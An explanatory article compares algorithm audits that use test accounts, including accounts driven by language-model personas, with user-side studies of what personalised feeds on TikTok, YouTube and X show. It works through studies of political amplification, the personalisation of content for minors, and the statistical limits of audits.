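# Algorithm audits compared with user-side inquiry for studying personalised media

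## What do algorithm audits and user-side studies each observe?

Personalised media are feeds, search results, video recommendations and similar services that use data about each user to choose what to show them. Software called a recommender system selects and ranks the items. Two people who open the same app at the same moment see different things, and nobody outside the company can see what every user was shown.

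Researchers have two ways to study what a personalised media service shows its users. In an algorithm audit, they repeatedly give the system chosen inputs, usually through accounts they run themselves, and infer from the outputs how it behaves. In a user-side inquiry, they study real people by recording what those people see, experimenting with their feeds, or asking them questions. The two approaches observe different things because of how personalisation works.

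### Personalisation as a loop

*Challenges in archiving the personalized web* (Le Merrer, Penzo and colleagues, 2024) describes personalisation as a cycle. The platform records how a user reacts to an item, such as where the mouse hovers or which videos the user finishes or drops. It stores those reactions and turns them into criteria for picking the next items. The user reacts to these, and the cycle repeats.

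TikTok describes its main feed in much the same way. The system scores each video on the estimated likelihood that the user will interact with it, and shows the videos with the highest scores. New users can state some interests, and the ranking adjusts from there (TikTok, 2023). But users send many of the signals without being conscious of it. In *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues give the example of how long someone watches a particular video.

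*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) also expresses the loop in symbols. $S$ stands for the attributes of a user that the platform can see or guess, such as age, and $H_{t-1}$ stands for everything the user has seen and done up to the previous step. The recommender system is an unknown rule $A$ that uses $S$ and $H_{t-1}$ to assign a probability to every item it might show. The platform serves an item $Z_t$ according to these probabilities, and the user responds with an action $B_t$ that depends on their own habits and tastes, written $\pi$. The pair $(Z_t, B_t)$ then joins the history, which influences the next item. Because a feed depends on both the platform's rule $A$ and the user's $\pi$, an outsider cannot tell from one person's feed how much each contributed.

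Recommendations can adapt quickly to what a user watches. In an experiment that Le Merrer and colleagues describe, automated accounts with no history watched YouTube. When accounts picked random videos from the homepage, about 97% of the recommendations they received were not children's content. Other accounts watched only children's videos, which made up most of their recommendations within three videos. The mix settled after the fifth.

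Personalisation makes a complete record of a site's recommendations impossible. If a site has 100 items and its recommendations depend only on the item on the screen, 100 visits will capture them all. If they depend on the last two items, there are 10,000 sequences to test, and if they depend on the last five, there are 10 billion. Broadcasters in France must give presidential candidates equal speaking time shortly before the vote, but such a rule is hard to apply to YouTube, where there is no common broadcast to time. In 2022, an automated account that had watched one YouTube video about Emmanuel Macron got roughly twice as many recommendations about Macron as about Éric Zemmour, and the reverse held after a video about Zemmour.

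### One evening, five measurements

If a nurse named Ines opens a video app on her phone after a late shift, a month before an election, a study of her evening could measure five things.

The platform holds an enormous number of videos, including thousands about the election. Over an hour, it shows a user 200 videos, nine of them political. Those 200 are her exposure, which is what the system puts in front of her, whether or not she pays attention to it. She flicks past most of them and watches 20 to the end, four of them political. Those 20 are her consumption, which is what she opens, watches or reads. She also interprets what she sees. She mistakes one sincere campaign video for satire, and thinks the app is showing her political videos because her brother borrowed her phone. Finally, the videos may have changed her, perhaps by making her less sure how to vote or perhaps only by tiring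 her.

Politics made up 4.5% of Ines's exposure and 20% of her consumption. Even if the counts were accurate, a researcher who measured one and reported it as the other would be wrong by a factor of more than four.

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, found gaps of this kind in six months of logs from a mobile news app. The study compared users' stated interests, the articles on their logged recommendation lists, and the articles they clicked. Of the 11,440 clicks that could be checked against a recommendation list from the same day, only 11.29% went to an article on the list, a little above the 9.13% expected by chance given that day's pool of recommended articles. Most clicks came through other routes, especially the app's headline sections. The lists also looked more varied than what users clicked, with the largest news category making up 37% of recommended items but 69%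 of clicks.

Some of that narrowing is an artefact of sample size. People click on far fewer articles than an app offers them, and a small sample tends to look less varied than a large one. When Park cut each user's exposure down to the same number of items as their clicks, most of the gap on one measure of variety disappeared, though clicks remained more concentrated. Users' stated interests matched their clicks only partly. They included the user's most-clicked category in 77% of cases, but shuffling the interests among users would still have produced a match in about 62%.

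The data come from one app, and its logs are incomplete. A recommended article may never have appeared on the user's screen, and a click does not prove that the user read to the end. The 11% figure therefore does not measure how much the recommender system influenced what people read, but it does show how wrong an analyst could be in treating a recommendation log as a record of reading.

Public arguments about feeds are often about amplification, which means showing more of some content than a stated baseline would show. The baseline is usually a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 automated accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 US election and found more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. They measured exposure relative to the chronological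 feed, which is not neutral either because its content depends on whom the account follows.

### Where audits came from

Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit in the 1970s as a field test for discrimination, according to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014). *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2024) describes an early case in which pairs of observers, either white or from an ethnic minority, visited 25 apartment houses advertising for tenants. All the pairs gave the same story about themselves. White pairs were told that an apartment was available 80% of the time, and minority pairs less than half the time.

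Tests of hiring used the post instead. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known example, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés. Those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Both tests compare the treatment of applicants who are alike in everything except one attribute, because a single rejection could not prove that the attribute made a difference.

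Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, applied the idea online after a Google search for her own name brought up an advertisement suggesting that she had an arrest record. She collected the advertisements that Google served for more than 2,000 names and found them up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest when the name was typically Black. Her audit did not establish why. Metaxa and colleagues point out that advertisers may have targeted those names, or that Google's software may have learned from searchers' behaviour which wording drew more clicks, which would be another case of the feedback loop.

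In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues proposed using this method to study internet platforms generally. They saw one large difference from the housing tests, which had estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually. An algorithm audit usually targets a single company, so it resembles investigative reporting more than a survey. They set out five designs for algorithm audits.

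| Design | What the researchers do | Main difficulty, for Sandvig and colleagues | Who controls the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Obtain and read the platform's algorithm | Companies keep it secret, and the code alone rarely reveals how it will behave on real data | No account |
| Non-invasive user audit | Question users about their normal use, or collect records of it | No random assignment, so causes are hard to establish; a good sample is expensive; memory is unreliable | A real person |
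| Scraping audit | Send automated requests to the platform and save the results | No random assignment; legal risk | Researchers, if there is an account at all |
| Sock-puppet audit | Run programs that pose as users | Deceives the platform and feeds it false data; legal risk | Researchers |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruit people to use the platform and pass on the results | Cost, unless the testers are volunteers | A real person |

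The legal worries concerned US computer-fraud law and have since eased somewhat. Urman and colleagues report that a US court ruled in 2020 that creating fictitious accounts on employment sites is not a crime.

### Who controls the account

Metaxa and colleagues define an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm and recording its outputs to infer how it works internally and what external effects it may have. They contrast this study of a system with the A/B test, in which a company studies users by giving them different versions of a product and comparing their behaviour. They write that studying the user is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for an audit.

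Common usage of "audit" is much looser. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025), a review that began at the European Commission's research centre, lists interviews and donated user data among the ways of collecting data for an audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), a British guide for regulators, lists the user survey as one of six kinds of audit. Morosini and colleagues classify Meta's experiments on its own users as "human-based audits". Even Sandvig and colleagues conceded of their non-invasive user audit that "it may be stretching a point to call it an audit".

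The word "audit" is used so broadly that a study's label is a poor guide to what its authors observed. Who controls the account is a much better guide, because the account's history shapes the feed. In an algorithm audit, researchers control the account and create that history themselves. A user-side inquiry studies an account controlled by a real person, with the history that person has built up. Park's work on the news app is therefore a user-side inquiry, although Park calls it an audit.

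Crowdsourced audits do too, despite the name that many authors give them. The recruits normally use their own accounts, with their existing histories. A case imagined in the 2014 paper is harder to classify. In it, volunteers act as secret shoppers and take on identities other than their own. If such a volunteer follows a script on a fresh account, the researchers control everything that matters, and the result is closer to a sock-puppet audit done by hand.

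Researchers could set up a test account (also called a sock puppet) that resembles Ines's and record every video the app shows it. This would show what the account is exposed to when it behaves as they have chosen. They could then create a second account that differs only in its stated age and see whether the feed changes, a comparison that no study of Ines herself could make. But because the researchers decide what the test account watches, it cannot show what Ines would have watched, or whether the videos would have led her to reconsider her vote.

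Studying Ines herself reveals her consumption as well as her exposure. She might install a browser extension, a small program that records the pages she sees, or give researchers a copy of her data from the platform, which they call data donation. An interview could reveal her theory about her brother, and an experiment that altered her feed could test whether the feed changed her. But these studies observe $A$ and $\pi$ mixed together. If her feed differs from a colleague's, the cause may be the platform's treatment of the two women or their different habits. Neither audits nor user-side studies reveal much of the platform's full stock of videos, since both depend mainly on what the system serves.

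### Three grounds of comparison

Validity is the degree to which a study measures what it is meant to measure and its results hold in ordinary use. A test account that watches every video to the end may produce an accurate record of a feed that no real user has ever received.

Coverage is the range of relevant users, content, devices and time that a study reaches. A desktop browser extension would have missed Ines's whole evening, because she was on her phone.

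A study is feasible if researchers can carry it out with the money, skills and permissions they can get. Le Merrer and colleagues observe that expanding a study with automated accounts costs little more than hosting them. A study with volunteers can grow only as fast as researchers can recruit them.

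## How does an audit with test accounts work?

As in the housing tests, researchers running an audit with test accounts change one thing about an account on a platform and keep everything else as constant as they can. Unlike a landlord, who answered each visitor once, a feed keeps reacting to what an account does, so researchers spend most of their effort controlling that reaction.

### The procedure

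Suppose researchers want to know whether a video app treats teenagers and adults differently. They need to indicate age in a way the platform can observe, usually through the date of birth entered at sign-up. Changing that date can also change how the account is set up. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) describes an audit that compared accounts aged 13 and 18. YouTube asked for a parent to configure the younger accounts, with options ranging from pre-approved videos only to something close to adult access. What those accounts saw therefore depended partly on the option chosen.

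The researchers then create accounts that match in everything else, including language, browser and location. Platforms infer location from a device's internet address, so auditors often route each account through a proxy, a relay computer in the chosen country. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, found that some of their proxies were not in the country the seller advertised, and suspected that this was why TikTok banned five of their accounts during the audit and 15 more afterwards. Test accounts also tend to breach a platform's terms of service. The YouTube audit in *Empire Amplifier* (2026) avoided proxies by running on machines in Kyrgyzstan, and it used each account only once so that the history from one run could not affect the next.

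A new account has no viewing history, so the researchers create one. They might have the account search for a topic and watch the results, or have it watch partisan videos, as Haroon and colleagues did in a large audit of YouTube. Researchers outside the company can't see the resulting profile, but they can check whether the training worked. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts searched for partisan channels and watched their videos. The researchers then checked each account's main feed to see which political leaning TikTok had inferred, before measuring how it ordered comments.

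Mosnar and colleagues checked whether TikTok had registered their test accounts' actions by requesting the accounts' records under European data-protection law. The watch histories matched what the accounts had done almost exactly, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only through the website. Without this check, an auditor could have concluded that likes barely affect the feed, when TikTok had never registered them.

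Once trained, the accounts browse by a fixed rule. Under one rule in the same study, accounts scrolled through 250 videos and watched each to the end or for two minutes, whichever came first. Accounts being compared browse at the same time, because the available videos change from day to day. Mosnar and colleagues found that in some earlier set-ups, accounts watched the videos they were supposedly interested in for less time than the rest, which would give a recommender system the opposite of the intended signal.

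The researchers record everything the platform serves, including items the account skips. *Empire Amplifier* collected recommendations from YouTube's homepage, search results, sidebar and autoplay, which starts another video when one ends. People or software then code the items, for instance as political or not, and the researchers compare the accounts.

The choice of measure can determine an audit's results. Mosnar and colleagues compared TikTok feeds by the proportion of hashtags their videos had in common, and found that feeds from different countries were about a tenth as similar as those of matched accounts in one country. When they counted two videos as similar if they shared at least one hashtag, similarity was around 65% across countries and 80–90% within one.

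### Why an audit needs identical twins

Two accounts that differ in age will see different posts, but even identical accounts will, because a platform may be testing a new feature on some users or mixing in unfamiliar videos to see how people react. The standard remedy, given in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), is to run one of the conditions twice. The duplicate accounts have identical settings and do the same things at the same time, so any difference between their results must be noise.

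In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, Boeker and Urman (2022) ran pairs of identical accounts that did nothing except scroll. Between 66% and 70% of the posts differed within a pair, depending on how many posts they collected. Finding that two-thirds of the posts differed between a German-language account and an English-language one would therefore not have been evidence that language mattered.

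For example, a hypothetical audit could use this baseline to test the effect of age. Two identical accounts with a stated age of 30 see 100 posts each, and 70 of the posts appear in both feeds. A third account, identical except for a stated age of 16, shares 62 of its 100 posts with one of the first two. So 38 of its posts differ, but we would expect 30 to differ even if the ages were the same. The other 8 posts may be due to age.

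Many audits report overlap as a Jaccard index, the number of items two feeds share divided by the number of distinct items across the two. The twins' feeds contained 130 distinct posts between them, so their index is 70/130, or 0.54. For the accounts of different ages it is 62/138, or 0.45. Readers comparing audits need to know which measure each one used.

One pair of twins is not enough, because overlap varies from pair to pair. Among Mosnar and colleagues' control accounts with the same set-up, similarity in hashtags averaged 11% but ranged from 2% to 28%. Suppose that in the hypothetical audit, overlap varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 6 points. The gap between a single pair of twins and a single mixed-age pair would have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points ($6 \times \sqrt{2}$), so a gap of 8 would be unremarkable even if the app ignored age. With 20 separate pairs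 of each kind, the standard error of the average gap drops to about 1.9 points, and an 8-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

Each run needs a separate pair of accounts. Boeker and Urman ran each scenario about 20 times, but mostly with the same two accounts, so an odd start could affect all the later runs through an account's history. They also saw the difference between feeds drop suddenly around weekends, which they attributed to software updates and smoothed out. Both accounts in a pair ran at the same time, so an update would at least have reached them together.

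Another weakness of overlap is that it shows only that feeds differ, not how. The eight posts in the example could be homework tips or advertisements for diet pills. To find out, the researchers have to code the content. They still need twins, because the share of diet advertisements will also vary by chance.

### Accounts with no history, a script or a language model

Auditors have to decide how closely an account should imitate a person. The simplest option is to give it no history. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, did this with the news section of YouTube in France, from January 2022 to the first round of that year's presidential election in April. Their software opened a clean browser with no cookies, picked a video at random from the news section and watched it for about five minutes. It then let autoplay choose four more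 videos, recorded the recommendations and destroyed the browser. They collected 1.31 million recommendations over more than 12,000 sessions. They coded the 1,000 most frequently recommended sources by hand, which covered almost 90% of the recommendations.

Established news outlets dominated the recommendations at the first video. Television channels received about 96,000 and radio stations 63,000, compared with 51,000 for creators native to YouTube, a category that includes politicians with their own channels. By the fifth video, recommendations for established outlets had fallen by 28.6% and those for native creators had risen by 27.5%. The press had the steepest fall, from 24,000 to 8,000. Among politicians, those on the far left and far right received nearly all the recommendations from the first step, while the centre, moderate left and moderate right each received only a few hundred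 over the whole study.

The direction of the political result is better supported than its size. Figeac and colleagues treat politicians as a subset of native creators, yet their total for the far left and far right, nearly 600,000, is about double what their step-by-step counts allow for all native creators. They also acknowledge that they measured recommendations but not supply. If Jean-Luc Mélenchon's movement uploaded far more videos than its centrist rivals did, a ranking with no political tilt could have produced much of the imbalance. Only the first step is free of viewing history, since each later recommendation could draw on what the browser had just played.

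Scripted accounts build a history by following simple rules. In Boeker and Urman's audit, one account in each pair might like every post with a hashtag from a list of interests such as football, food and cats, while the other scrolled past the same number of posts at the same speed. This method isolates the effect of a single action and is easy to repeat, but it is crude, because real users don't like every video tagged with one of their interests.

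A language model can identify relevant videos more precisely than a list of hashtags can. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), a model reads a video's description and transcript and judges whether it fits the account's assigned topic and stance. A fixed rule then determines what the account does, so the researchers still decide how an interested user behaves.

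Morosini and colleagues went further and let the model pick the action as well.

### The audit of X with language-model agents

Each account in their audit had a persona, which was a description of an invented American included in the instructions for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The team drew ages, places, races and education levels from US population statistics, and political outlooks from a typology by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. One persona was a Black graduate from Tennessee on the disaffected left. For every post on the screen, the model received its text and the persona, explained its reaction, and chose to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

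The team used 1,120 accounts, 80 for each of 14 personas, and divided each persona's accounts at random into four groups of 20. One group had a profile that matched the persona. In each of the others, the team changed one detail that X could see: the birth date, the location implied by the internet address, or the gender implied by the display name. The instructions to the model stayed the same. An account could therefore behave like a 25-year-old woman while its birth date on X was that of a 55-year-old.

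The comparison estimates this quantity:

$$\Delta_\pi(s_1, s_0) = E[Y \mid S=s_1, \pi] - E[Y \mid S=s_0, \pi]$$

$Y$ is whatever the researchers measure about the feed, such as the percentage of toxic posts. As before, $S$ is what the platform can see about the user, and $\pi$ is how the user behaves, which the persona fixes. Here $S$ is a signal such as stated age, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are two values of it, such as 55 and 25. $E$ means the average over all the ways a run could turn out, and the vertical bar means "given". In this example, the formula is the average percentage of toxic posts for accounts that behave in a certain way and give their age as 55, minus the average for accounts that behave in the same way and give their age as 25.

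A study of real users usually cannot make this subtraction, because 55-year-olds and 25-year-olds also behave differently. Even with $\pi$ fixed, the test accounts may take different actions. If X shows the "older" account angrier posts on the first day, the model will react to those posts, and the feeds may drift further apart. The formula counts that drift as part of the effect of age, as it should if the aim is to learn how a change of age affects a feed over time.

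The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. Each was scheduled for eight daily sessions of about ten minutes each, half on X's ranked "For You" feed and half on the chronological one. X's verification checks stopped many accounts at sign-up, and only 826 of the planned 1,120 ran. They recorded over 200,000 exposures.

The percentages in the last column are relative. Toxic content, for example, made up 3.9% of posts in the chronological feed and roughly 5.4% in the ranked one.

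| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Change in ranked feed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% (+14.4 to +69.7) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% (+23.7 to +41.6) |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% (+15.8 to +31.9) |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% (+9.1 to +19.8) |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (−14.6 to +2.1) |

The averages combine different results for left- and right-leaning personas. For accounts with left-leaning personas, the ranked feed contained 80% more toxic content than the chronological one, while for right-leaning personas there was no significant change. Ranking increased right-leaning posts by a similar amount in both groups. It did not increase left-leaning posts in either group, and it reduced them by 17% for right-leaning personas.

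Another audit of X in the same season found a more symmetrical pattern. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 accounts without a language model in October and November, divided into left-leaning, right-leaning, balanced and neutral groups. Both partisan groups saw more of their own side and less of the other. But the accounts expressed their politics through whom they followed and did not react to posts, and the study concentrated on posts from authors the accounts did not follow, which have no chronological baseline. The two audits' results could both be correct for the accounts they used.

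Changing a test account's age, gender or location had little effect overall. Morosini and colleagues measured how much more of each type of content the ranked feed contained than the chronological one, and tested whether that gap changed with each of these three signals. Across six types of content, this gave 18 estimates, of which only two were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An older stated age widened the gap in toxic content by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location narrowed the gap in polarising content by 1.6 points. Neither result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

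They then looked at each persona separately and found 26 significant effects out of 252, compared with about 13 expected by chance alone. Some effects ran in opposite directions for different personas, so they cancelled out in the average. For every type of content, joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that the persona-level effects were all zero.

### Do the model's biases cancel?

The obvious objection is that GPT-4o is not an American voter. Morosini and colleagues reply that for the comparison of signals it does not have to be, because the same model with the same persona drives the accounts on both sides of the subtraction. If the model's quirks add an amount $b$ to the outcome, the calculation becomes

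$$(m_1 + b) - (m_0 + b) = m_1 - m_0$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are what a real person with that persona would have seen under each signal. The bias disappears.

The algebra is correct, but it requires $b$ to be the same on both sides. A real user's feed might be 6% toxic with an older stated age and 5% with a younger one. If the model's habits add 3 points to each, the audit measures 9% and 8%, and the difference is still one point. But the habits might also change how much the platform relies on age. An account that reacts to nearly everything gives a recommender system so much evidence about its tastes that the system may rely little on stated age. Both feeds might then be 9% toxic, and the audit would show no effect of age even though age would change a real user's feed.

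The accounts had to react to at least one in every five posts, and they reacted to about three. They opened the replies in 57% of the logged actions and liked the post in just under 6%. They followed only 13 authors in more than 240,000 actions. People seem unlikely to use X this way. Morosini and colleagues claim only that additive bias cancels, and they are right. Their estimate is a real effect for accounts that behave this way, but the subtraction cannot test the assumption that the effect is the same for people.

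The argument also does not extend to the level of amplification, as they acknowledge. The table above compares two feeds within one account, and the model's habits do not cancel out in that comparison because they affect the two feeds differently. The ranked feed can respond to every like and every opened reply, whereas the chronological feed depends on whom the account follows, which hardly changed after the model chose an initial set of accounts. If GPT-4o opens the replies to angry posts more often than people do, and X counts this as interest, the 39% figure for toxic content is too high for real users.

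Some evidence suggests that the model's behaviour did not create the pattern. On the accounts' first day, when X had little behaviour to learn from, the ranked feed already contained 38% more toxic content, 30% more right-leaning content and 48% more polarising content than the chronological feed. The excess of toxic content barely changed afterwards, while the excesses of right-leaning and polarising content shrank within a week. The direction of the results therefore probably does not depend on weeks of unusual clicking, though their exact size may.

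The near-absence of demographic effects also needs careful interpretation, because the audit could reliably detect only large ones. A study has about a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate. For age and toxic content, the reported interval implies a standard error of 0.4 points, so the audit could reliably detect an effect of about 1.1 points. The whole gap in toxic content between the two feeds was only 1.15 points on this measure, so the audit could reliably detect an effect of stated age only if it nearly doubled or nearly eliminated that gap.

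For a single persona, the audit can detect only much larger differences. With 20 accounts on each side, the same calculation gives a minimum detectable difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which rises to slightly more than one with the 15 or so accounts left after failures at sign-up. Effects of that size would be visible almost without statistics. With so few accounts, the calculated uncertainty also tends to be too low, which could by itself produce more than the expected 13 significant results. Morosini and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and it is best read as a reason to run a larger audit on fewer personas.

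X may also have missed some of the signals. It receives a birth date directly, but it would have to infer gender from a name, and the researchers could not check whether it did. A null result for gender might mean that X treats men and women alike, or that it had not inferred the accounts' genders.

### Auditing what minors see

Test accounts can help answer questions about children that are hard to study with real users. Researchers who recruit teenagers need their consent and usually their parents', and then have to work with whatever those teenagers already watch. With test accounts, they can create a 16-year-old and a 21-year-old with the same viewing history, a pair they could not find among real users, and no child has to look at anything. *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (2025) audited TikTok's service for under-13s without human subjects and found that 83% of the content was not aimed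 at children.

In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) used pairs of this kind to test the European Union's Digital Services Act. The act bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests. But it only counts something as an advertisement if the platform itself is paid to promote it. When a cosmetics company pays an influencer to praise a lipstick, TikTok receives nothing for the promotion, so the ban does not apply.

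The researchers created four pairs of accounts, each with a minor aged 16 or 17 and an adult aged 20 or 21. The two accounts in a pair shared a gender and an interest: beauty, fitness, gaming or politics. All of them appeared to be in Germany, and the researchers indicated their ages to TikTok only through the birth dates. On the first day, each account searched for its topic and watched, liked and bookmarked relevant videos. Then, for ten days in December 2025, the pairs browsed in parallel for an hour a day. A language model classified each video by whether it fitted the interest. The account watched, liked and bookmarked the videos that fitted and skipped the rest.

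Another model used three frames from each video to sort it into one of four groups: formal advertisements sold by TikTok, commercial videos that the creator had labelled, commercial videos with no label, and everything else. Two of the researchers checked 113 of its decisions by hand and agreed with about 90%. The team dropped the politics pair because its feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, which neither the model nor the human checkers could classify well. The three remaining pairs received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 were commercial.

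| Interest and age of account | Formal advertisements | Other commercial videos | Share of those matching the interest | Same topic's share for other accounts in the age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 21 | 148 | 91.9% | 5.6% |
| Beauty, 21 | 6 | 240 | 64.2% | 3.7% |
| Fitness, 17 | 0 | 45 | 88.9% | 5.2% |
| Fitness, 20 | 301 | 233 | 91.8% | 24.6% |
| Gaming, 16 | 7 | 44 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
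| Gaming, 21 | 208 | 93 | 88.2% | 0.8% |

The minors saw 28 formal advertisements, compared with 515 for the adults, and Solarova and colleagues found no consistent sign that TikTok had matched the minors' advertisements to their interests. But about nine in ten of the other commercial videos shown to minors fitted the account's interest, and creators had labelled only 14 of the 237. For the girl interested in beauty, these videos made up more than a fifth of her feed.

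To measure profiling, the researchers subtracted the last column of the table from the one before it. This gave 84 to 93 percentage points for the minors, five to eight times the figures for formal advertisements shown to adults. The adults' figures for unlabelled and labelled commercial videos were nearly as high, at 60 to 87 points. The audit therefore shows that teenagers' protection from targeted advertising covers only content that meets the legal definition of an advertisement, not that TikTok singles teenagers out.

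Some of this follows from the study's design. TikTok's software treats an unlabelled promotion for a video game as a video about games, and the accounts liked and bookmarked every video about games that they were shown. The study does not report how closely the non-commercial videos matched the accounts' interests, so it cannot show whether commercial videos were more personalised than the rest of the feed. This may not matter much for the legal argument, since the teenager receives tailored promotion either way.

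A more serious gap is that the audit had only one account for each combination of age and interest. The significance tests treated the videos in each feed as independent, although they all came from one account with one history. Differences as large as 0 formal advertisements against 301 are unlikely to be noise. But the difference was reversed for the beauty pair, with 21 for the minor and 6 for the adult. Without a second 16-year-old's account interested in beauty, the audit can't show whether TikTok treats that topic differently or the account was a fluke.

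Solarova and colleagues list further limits. Their audit covered one country for ten days, and it used new accounts for invented teenagers who each had a single interest, whereas real teenagers have several. The findings also concern only advertising. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results on harmful videos, in which youth and adult accounts saw almost the same content.

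## Do findings from test accounts hold for real users, and for how long?

An audit can accurately describe the feeds of its test accounts but still mislead readers about the feeds of real users. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that platforms adjust their recommendations over time, so a new account's feed may differ from the feed of someone who has used the platform for years. They advise later auditors to use older accounts. They still consider their findings generalisable to other topics and countries, but six accounts in one country are weak evidence for that.

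Findings from test accounts may not hold for real users because the accounts had settings that few users have, because the platform has changed since the test, or because people don't behave as the software running the accounts did.

### Settings that few users have

On a live platform, auditors can't tell how much an unrealistic setting has distorted their results, because they have no correct answer to compare them with. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) avoided this problem by building an imitation of Twitter, where they could see every feed and change one setting at a time.

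The simulated users were modelled on 6,363 real accounts that took part in French political discussion on Twitter. Each simulated user logged in once a day for 15 days in March 2023. At each login, the software gathered the tweets that the user's followed accounts had posted or shared in the previous 18 hours, and sorted them into two feeds. One feed was chronological, and the other ranked tweets by the estimated probability that the user would like them plus the estimated probability that the user would retweet them. These estimates came from a statistical model trained on the timelines of volunteers who had installed a browser extension. The simulated user then read the first 5 to 100 tweets of each feed, with a median of 30, a range also based on the volunteers.

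The measured effect of ranking on tweet age depended heavily on how many accounts a user followed. In one earlier audit of Twitter, each test account followed between 55 and 59 others. Three-quarters of real users followed more than 150, and a third followed over 1,000. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked only at users who followed between 10 and 100 accounts, the median tweet was 2.8 hours old in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours old in the ranked one. With a realistic spread of users, the figures were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. An auditor using only the sparse accounts would have concluded that ranking made the median tweet less than twice as old, rather than the nearly sixfold increase found for the realistic population.

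The reason is that someone who follows a thousand accounts receives so many tweets that the newest 30 cover only a short time, while the ranking can still choose from all 18 hours. Ranking also concentrated feeds on fewer authors, and this effect too grew with the number of accounts followed. (One sentence in the paper has it the other way round, but the correlations next to it and the paper's discussion both point to a growing gap.)

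Longer sessions narrowed the differences between the ranked and chronological feeds. The median tweet in the ranked feed was about 11 times as old as in the chronological feed in sessions of 10 tweets, but about four times as old in sessions of 50. The gap in the variety of authors also shrank. Variety was measured by perplexity, which rises as it gets harder to predict whose tweet will appear. The ranked feed's perplexity was 40% lower than the chronological feed's in an audit that recorded only the top 10 tweets, and 30% lower with realistic session lengths. Both feeds draw on the same pool of tweets, so they have more in common the further a user scrolls.

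Earlier auditors of Twitter had recorded at least 15 tweets per session in one case and 50 in another. About three-quarters of the volunteers' desktop sessions were longer than 15 tweets, and about three-quarters were shorter than 50. If an audit's accounts follow 55 others and read 50 tweets at a time, both choices therefore probably lead it to understate the effect of ranking.

### A right-wing advantage that depends on the grouping

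Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used the simulation to ask whether ranking favours one side in politics. They took a set of tweets $T$, such as those by one party's members of parliament, and a group of users $U$, and counted each appearance of a tweet in a feed as one impression. Their amplification ratio is

$$a(T,U)=\frac{\text{impressions of } T \text{ in the ranked feeds of } U}{\text{impressions of } T \text{ in the chronological feeds of } U}-1$$

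If a party's tweets appear 200 times in chronological feeds and 250 times in ranked ones, the amplification ratio is $250/200-1=0.25$, or 25%. Zero means ranking made no difference to how often the tweets appeared, and a negative ratio means ranking made them appear less often.

Across all users, ranking amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones. Tweets from far-right members of parliament appeared 70% more often in ranked feeds than in chronological ones. A 2021 study by Twitter's researchers, using data on nearly two million users, also found that the mainstream right was amplified more than the mainstream left.

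The results changed when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti grouped users by political leaning. For users on the far left, ranking increased tweets from communist members of parliament by 42% and cut tweets from LREM, Emmanuel Macron's centrist party, by 31%. Users in the centre and on the far right also saw more from politicians close to their own views, and the amplification fell as political distance increased. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the ranking "merely favors content aligned with users' ideological preferences".

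A ranking rule that treats both sides the same can still amplify one side's politicians more if a larger share of their audience already agrees with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ranking adds 50% to the impressions of tweets from a user's own side and removes 30% from those of the other side. In chronological feeds, left-wing politicians get 600 impressions from left-leaning users and 400 from right-leaning ones. Ranking changes these to 900 and 280, a total gain of 18%. Right-wing politicians get 900 impressions from right-leaning users and 100 from left-leaning ones, which become 1,350 and 70, a total gain of 42%.

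Auditors need the total to tell whether ranking enlarges the audience of right-wing politicians, but it is a poor guide to whether the software is tilted towards right-wing content. For that question, they have to analyse left- and right-leaning users separately. A tilt can remain even then. In the audit of X after the 2024 US election, Morosini and colleagues found that ranking increased right-leaning posts for both left- and right-leaning personas.

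In one exception to the pattern, the simulation showed far-left users about twice as many tweets from some far-right politicians in the ranked feed as in the chronological one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti explain this with a second political dimension, hostility to elites, on which those politicians and the far-left users were close. A left-right scale alone would not have explained the result.

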